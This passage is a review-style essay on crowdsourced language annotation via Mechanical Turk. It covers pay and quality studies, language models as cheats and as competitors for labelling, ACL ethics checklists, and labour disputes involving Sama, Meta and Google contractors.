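Dube and colleagues compared the reward for about 645,000 batches of HITs with the time each batch took to disappear from the site. Better-paid tasks may also be harder or duller, so they used machine learning to adjust for the wording of the task, its size and other features. They also reanalysed five experiments that had set pay at random. In one, researchers invited 1,800 Turkers to classify an Amazon review as positive or negative, and offered each of three equal groups a different amount. 357 people accepted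 at three cents, 351 at four cents and 371 at five cents, so raising the pay by two thirds brought in 4% more workers.

An employer in this position will often complain of a shortage of workers. Each extra worker is worth much more than the wage, so the Requester would gladly take more people at the current price. But a higher price would attract few of them, and the Requester would also have to pay it to everyone who would have come anyway, so it is cheaper to keep the price low and wait. Fort and colleagues were therefore probably right that low pay did not require a surplus of Turkers, although this explanation, unlike theirs, does not rely on cheats.

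In a 2018 draft, Dube and colleagues calculated that if Requesters fully used their power over pay, workers would receive less than 20% of the value they produced. That figure depends on a model of how Requesters behave, which may not fit the many academics who set pay by copying one another. The measurements of how workers respond to pay are more reliable, and they count slightly against the lemons argument, which requires low pay to drive good workers away. But they only show whether people take a particular task, and someone who accepts three cents today may still leave the site next year.

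Dube and colleagues suggest that Turkers stayed with poorly paid tasks partly because they could not sort the list by actual hourly pay. Turkers also had trouble telling which Requesters were reliable. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy? (2015)* describes an audit in which a worker did tasks without knowing the employers' reputations. Working only for those with good reputations would have raised the worker's wages by 40%. The information problem that Fort and colleagues describe therefore affected both Requesters and workers.

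### What careful Requesters got

A month after the article appeared, linguists and psychologists who ran experiments on MTurk met in Boulder, Colorado, and reported a much better experience. The organisers, Munro and Tily (2011), write in *Workshop Summary* that attendees found that workers took their tasks seriously and few cheated.

One explanation, from Lukas Biewald, who had run what was for a time the largest operation on the site, was that cheating only began above a certain volume. Nobody would write a program to fake a few hundred answers, but it was worth doing for a company that wanted 100,000. Participants also suggested that a written sentence was harder to fake than a multiple-choice answer, and that language experiments were fun. Many of the labs paid above the market rate, by choice or because their IRB required it. They worked out how long each person had taken and made up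 the difference with a bonus. Even with the bonus, this usually cost much less than bringing people into a laboratory.

These reports came from enthusiasts describing their own projects, and Munro and Tily admit that cheating is hard to detect when a question has no right answer. Linguists who want to know how a sentence sounds to ordinary people also have different needs from researchers who want expert labels. Still, the reports count against the idea that the site had filled up with bad workers by 2011. They fit better with Ipeirotis's view that the site had good workers but Requesters had to find them.

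A randomised trial ten years later tested ways of doing so. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data*, asked Turkers to write multiple-choice questions about short passages. The aim was questions that people could answer easily and software could not. They set pay at a minimum of $15 an hour for everyone and assigned people at random to four procedures:

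- One group simply wrote questions.
- A second group also had to explain each question, which did not help. Many people pasted the same explanation several times.
- A third group took a tutorial and went through three practice rounds, with experts grading their work and dropping the weakest each time.
- A fourth group had similar training, but other Turkers did most of the grading.

On questions where all the human checkers agreed, people beat a standard language model by 7.0 percentage points in the first group and by 13.9 points in the group trained by experts. When Turkers did the grading, the gap was 9.7 points. Against a stronger model, the gap with Turkers was smaller than in the group with no training.

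All four groups had the same minimum pay, so the trial doesn't show what happens at two dollars an hour, but it does show that decent pay is not enough without training. The training also had drawbacks. Checkers agreed unanimously on 58% of the expert-trained group's questions, compared with 71% of the untrained group's, so some of the extra difficulty probably came from ambiguity. Each question cost $3.76 instead of $1.75, or $4.23 including the experts' time. Only a fifth of the people who finished the tutorial reached the final round. This process is close to the traditional method that MTurk was supposed to replace, in which a project selects a few people, trains them and checks their work.

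### Language models as cheats and as competitors

Written answers became easy to fake once anyone could use ChatGPT. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 Turkers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They looked for signs of machine writing and recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted an answer. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and summarising is a job people would readily give to a chatbot, so the figure should not be applied to all tasks. But a Requester who wanted human writing could no longer assume that fluent text came from a careful person, which worsened the problem at the centre of the lemons argument.

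Screening also became less reliable. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that answers online surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch careless respondents. The result shows that such cheating is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

For simple labels, researchers could also use a model instead of Turkers. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and Turkers label tweets and news articles by topic, stance and similar categories. ChatGPT was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average and cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of what Turkers cost. It needed only the instructions, whereas Yelp had needed 12 million reviews to beat Turkers at one task. Gilardi and colleagues measured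 accuracy against the labels of trained research assistants, so a researcher who wants to check a model this way still has to pay for some careful human annotation.

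## Did the field change its habits, and did the warnings come true?

Fort and colleagues predicted that funders would become unwilling to pay for careful human annotation once they were used to MTurk prices. An agency choosing between two proposals would prefer the one that promised 10 or 100 times as much data for the same money, so even researchers who disliked MTurk would have to use it.

They gave no example of a funder that had behaved in this way. Fort and Adda repeated the warning in two follow-up papers with other co-authors, again without an example. Sagot, Fort and colleagues presented it to French-speaking researchers that same summer in *Un turc mécanique pour les ressources linguistiques* (2011), and Fort, Adda and colleagues still wrote only that agencies "could become more reluctant" to pay normal costs in *Crowdsourcing for Language Resource Development* (2014). No study seems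 to have compared grants for language resources before and after MTurk, so the prediction remains untested.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) write in *Beyond Fair Pay* that crowdworkers have mostly replaced expert annotators and linguistics students because they are cheaper, faster and easier to hire in large numbers. Fort, Adda and Cohen feared this outcome, but researchers may have wanted cheap labels even without pressure from funders. Some funders also supported work that paid far more than the going rate. For *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) aimed to pay Turkers $12 an hour, with support from the American defence research agency DARPA, Bloomberg and the Allen Institute for AI.

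The follow-up papers make a better case for a related claim, that the prices researchers advertised understated the cost of using MTurk. Those prices left out the time spent building the task, dealing with cheats and checking the answers. Rare skills also cost more. According to Sagot and colleagues, one team first paid Turkers $5 per hour of speech transcribed, but had to pay about seven times as much for Korean. A funder who used the advertised prices as a benchmark would therefore have underestimated the cost.

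### The alternatives to MTurk

One of the cheaper methods the article recommends is to have software label the text first and a person correct the labels. Sagot and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on parts of speech, in which an expert marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Labelling 50 sentences from scratch took about 40 minutes and gave enough examples to train a rough tool. Correcting that tool's output was almost as fast as correcting the output of the best software of the time. At that speed, an expert could label 10,000 sentences in about 100 hours.

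By the same figures, labelling all 10,000 sentences from scratch would take about 133 hours, so the tool saves a quarter of the time. Sagot and colleagues call their estimates very rough, but that saving is far smaller than the nine tenths that the article attributes to MTurk. The proposal has still held up better than the others, because a language model can now make the first attempt and, for simple labels, can often replace the annotator.

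Games with a purpose had early success. The ESP Game, in which players label images, attracted 13,500 people and produced 1.3 million labels within months of its launch. *Phrase Detectives* showed that a game could also train its players for a harder task, finding the words in a text that refer to the same thing. But the follow-up papers make the article's distinction between games and microwork less clear, and they concede that even writing for Wikipedia is a job, though an unpaid one.

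Shmueli and colleagues found only a few NLP papers that added game elements to paid tasks. They also warned that the rewards in such games could encourage addictive behaviour. By then MTurk had added a game-like feature of its own, a "Daily Goals Dashboard" where Turkers could set targets for HITs and earnings.

Fort, Adda and Cohen also suggested that the ACL and ISCA, the speech researchers' association, look into creating their own microwork site, with high standards for language and employment. Sagot and colleagues proposed a version run by European research institutions, along with a guide to good practice. They doubted that either would slow the spread of MTurk, since researchers would cite pragmatism and competition from teams across the Atlantic. So they also proposed a quality and ethics label that learned societies could award to language resources. Neither association seems to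 have opened such a site. Shmueli and colleagues found that 80% of the crowdsourced tasks they identified in papers from 2015 to 2020 had used MTurk.

The Ethics and Big Data Charter, which Fort and Adda's circle wrote with French research associations, companies and the CNRS, had more effect. It is a form that data set providers fill in. The first part covers how the provider chose the workers, their skills, their legal relationship with the provider, and how quality was checked. The other parts cover copyright and any special laws, such as those on personal data. In 2014, Fort and colleagues reported that some French funding agencies, which they did not name, had made the charter part of their project selection.

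This is the only reported case of funders acting on the campaign, and it counts against the prediction that they would simply favour the lowest price. As its drafters describe it, the charter requires disclosure but sets no minimum wage. An agency could learn from the form that a project relied on badly treated workers, but it would still have to decide whether to fund the project.

### Rules on pay and ethical review

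The article's last proposal was that researchers press funders to require IRB approval and fair labour practices for crowdsourced work. Shmueli and colleagues later examined 6,776 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Only 122 of these mentioned payment, and only 14 mentioned an IRB. Many of the papers that discussed money gave the cost of each task or of the whole data set but not workers' hourly earnings, the same kind of reporting that had annoyed Fort, Adda and Cohen.

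Some researchers may have obtained ethics approval without mentioning it, and others may not have needed it. American rules require review only for research on "human subjects", meaning research that collects information *about* a person. Marking nouns and verbs reveals little about the worker, but deciding which posts count as hate speech may reveal political views. MTurk also gave Requesters a permanent identifier for each Turker, which a web search could sometimes link to the person's reviews on Amazon. Shmueli and colleagues call the status of crowdworkers a grey area, but they insist that only the review board can decide whether a study is exempt.

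They also treat the article rather unfairly. They describe a consensus that fair pay settles the ethical questions and makes IRB review unnecessary, and cite the article as an example. But the sentence they quote only reports that few universities had insisted on such review. Two pages later, Fort, Adda and Cohen ask researchers to encourage funders to require it.

Shmueli and colleagues point out that requiring IRB approval for every crowdsourced study would put university researchers at a disadvantage, since the rules generally do not cover research in companies. IRBs were also designed to protect people from harmful experiments, so they are a roundabout way to regulate wages.

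Most of the new rules eventually came from conferences. The ACL's *Ethics FAQ* for its 2021 meeting asked authors to explain how they had ensured fair pay for crowdworkers and to say whether an IRB had approved the project. That December, the editors of ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared system for peer review, announced a fuller checklist in *Arr Changes December* (2021). According to the NAACL conference organisers' *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, this checklist drew heavily on one from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

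The current ACL checklist asks how researchers recruited and paid their annotators, and whether the pay was adequate given, for example, where the annotators live. It also asks about consent, ethics board approval or exemption, and the instructions annotators received. According to the ACL's summary, authors may answer "no" if they justify it. Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. Since EMNLP 2025, the completed checklist has appeared with each accepted paper, as the editors announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

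In its *ethical review recommendations*, the ACL credits Karën Fort and Min-Yen Kan with some of its ethics resources.

Some evidence suggests that direct questions change what researchers report. In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) counted disclosures at NeurIPS before and after the conference introduced its checklist in 2021. The table compares their figures with those from Shmueli and colleagues and from a sample of psychology papers.

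| Papers that used crowdworkers | Number | Mentioned pay | Mentioned ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three NLP conferences, 2015–2020 | 703 | 17% | 2% |
| NeurIPS, 2018 | 24 | 4% | 0% |
| NeurIPS, 2020 | 34 | 12% | 18% |
| NeurIPS, 2021 (first checklist) | 48 | 54% | 19% |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | 268 | 65% | 72% |

The NeurIPS samples are small, but the jump in pay disclosures is too large to dismiss. The checklist had a direct question about the estimated hourly wage. Its question about IRB approval was qualified with "if applicable", and mentions of review hardly changed. Psychologists usually study the workers' own behaviour, which explains only some of the difference in review. Even among papers on behaviour, 45% at NeurIPS mentioned a review, compared with 73% in psychology.

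Disclosure is still a weaker remedy than the funding conditions Fort, Adda and Cohen wanted. A funder can set conditions in advance, whereas a conference sees a paper after the researchers have collected the data and paid the workers. The ACL's form also leaves authors to judge whether they paid workers adequately.

### What later researchers took from the article

Later researchers have cited the article mainly for its account of wages and rights. Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) cite it in *Ethics Whitepaper*, a guide to research on large language models, when they discuss pay below $2 an hour and the lack of guaranteed payment or legal redress. They advise researchers to treat crowdworkers as human participants, obtain their consent and seek ethical approval where it applies. They overstate the view of Shmueli and colleagues by crediting them with a firm position that crowdworkers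 are human participants. Neither work discusses the article's argument about funding.

Kummerfeld also cites the article on Turkers' poor wages and lack of rights, but identifies a problem that requesters can't solve by paying more for their own tasks. Requesters who pay well often admit only Turkers with thousands of approved HITs, so newcomers must do a lot of badly paid work before they can earn a fair wage. A common threshold was 5,000 HITs, which Turkers reported taking a median of 2.25 months to reach.

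Kummerfeld describes this as full-time effort, though the calculation assumes 20 hours a week, or nearly 200 hours in all. The figure also comes from a handful of Reddit threads, where people reported taking anywhere from a month to a year. Still, a Requester who pays $12 an hour but requires 5,000 approved HITs is relying on low-paid work for other Requesters to screen the workers.

To test whether the threshold was necessary, Kummerfeld gave two language tasks to Turkers with different records. More than 200 people completed each one. Requesters could lower the threshold to 2,500 HITs without much loss of quality, and even further for some tasks. An approval rate below 99% was a much clearer sign of poor work. But Kummerfeld acknowledges that relying on that rate gives more power to Requesters who reject work unfairly.

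The article addressed its proposals to researchers, their associations and their funders, and gave Turkers no part in setting the rules. For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), which does not cite the article, Huang, Fleisig and Klein asked Turkers what they wanted. They collected 207 responses and discarded 59 as spam or incomplete. On average, the remaining 148 respondents would not accept a task that paid less than $13.72 an hour. They ranked pay as the most important sign of a reasonable Requester, followed by clear instructions. Unexplained rejections also frustrated them, and 22.4% said a Requester had unfairly rejected their work because they had finished too quickly.

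In the survey, 70.4% of respondents said they earned more on MTurk than they would elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of exploitation and with the low wages in the logs that Hara and colleagues collected. But the respondents were Americans who happened to see the survey first, and such people may be unusually skilled at finding good tasks. Huang and colleagues recommend paying about $15 an hour, and advise against much higher rates because these attract spammers and make honest workers rush.

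### From Samasource to Sama

Fort, Adda and Cohen presented Samasource as a model of a better site, saying that it offered "at least a fair wage" and identified its workers by name. Sagot and colleagues added that its pay scales varied by country. In 2014, Fort and colleagues still praised it as an ethical organisation that trained very poor people and paid them properly. Its projects included translating Creole text messages after the earthquake in Haiti so that victims and foreign rescuers could communicate.

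Samasource later renamed itself Sama and took on work for large technology companies. In January 2023, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that Sama had paid workers in Kenya about $1.32 to $2 an hour, after tax, to label text for OpenAI. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Some of the text described child sexual abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI needed the labels for a tool to detect such material and keep it out of ChatGPT's answers.

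Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. The company had ended the work early, in February 2022.

The lower figures are close to the median Turker's $1.77 an hour. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sama, because two dollars buys more in Nairobi than in the United States, where most Turkers lived, and because Sama's workers had regular salaries. But Fort, Adda and Cohen had recommended the organisation without giving researchers a way to check that a site's wages were fair, or stayed fair as its business changed.

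The article also does not discuss harm from disturbing material, which became central to the later disputes. Shmueli and colleagues point out that in 2000 the Linguistic Data Consortium, a major producer of language resources, was already arranging activities to relieve stress among people who annotated broadcast news. Some annotators had reported nightmares about the work.

ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* now allow reviewers to request an in-depth ethics review when annotators had to read potentially traumatising text. A simpler precaution is to warn annotators beforehand. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 30.9% of Turkers most wanted a warning that named the type of content, such as homophobia, but researchers usually gave only a general one.

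Sama's work for Facebook led to the longest legal fight. Its staff in Nairobi looked for illegal or banned posts, and Huang and colleagues cite interviews in which these workers described severe distress, too few breaks and poor support. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya in 2022. More than 180 other moderators sued the next year over losing their jobs. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face both cases in the country, but it did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

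Fort, Adda and Cohen expected start-ups to compete with MTurk, and warned that some were ethically worse. They did not foresee how much of the work would move to outsourcing firms that hire and manage workers directly. A Turker could return an upsetting HIT without penalty, which is harder for an employee with a quota. But employees can meet their colleagues and sue their employer. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on AI systems and social media for outsourcing firms voted in Nairobi to form a union.

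Better pay has not ended such disputes. In September 2025, WIRED reported that more than 200 contractors who evaluated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs amid a conflict over pay and working conditions. They worked through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, which paid some specialist raters $28 to $32 an hour. At least two workers complained to the American labour board that they had lost their jobs unfairly. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and responsible for working conditions.
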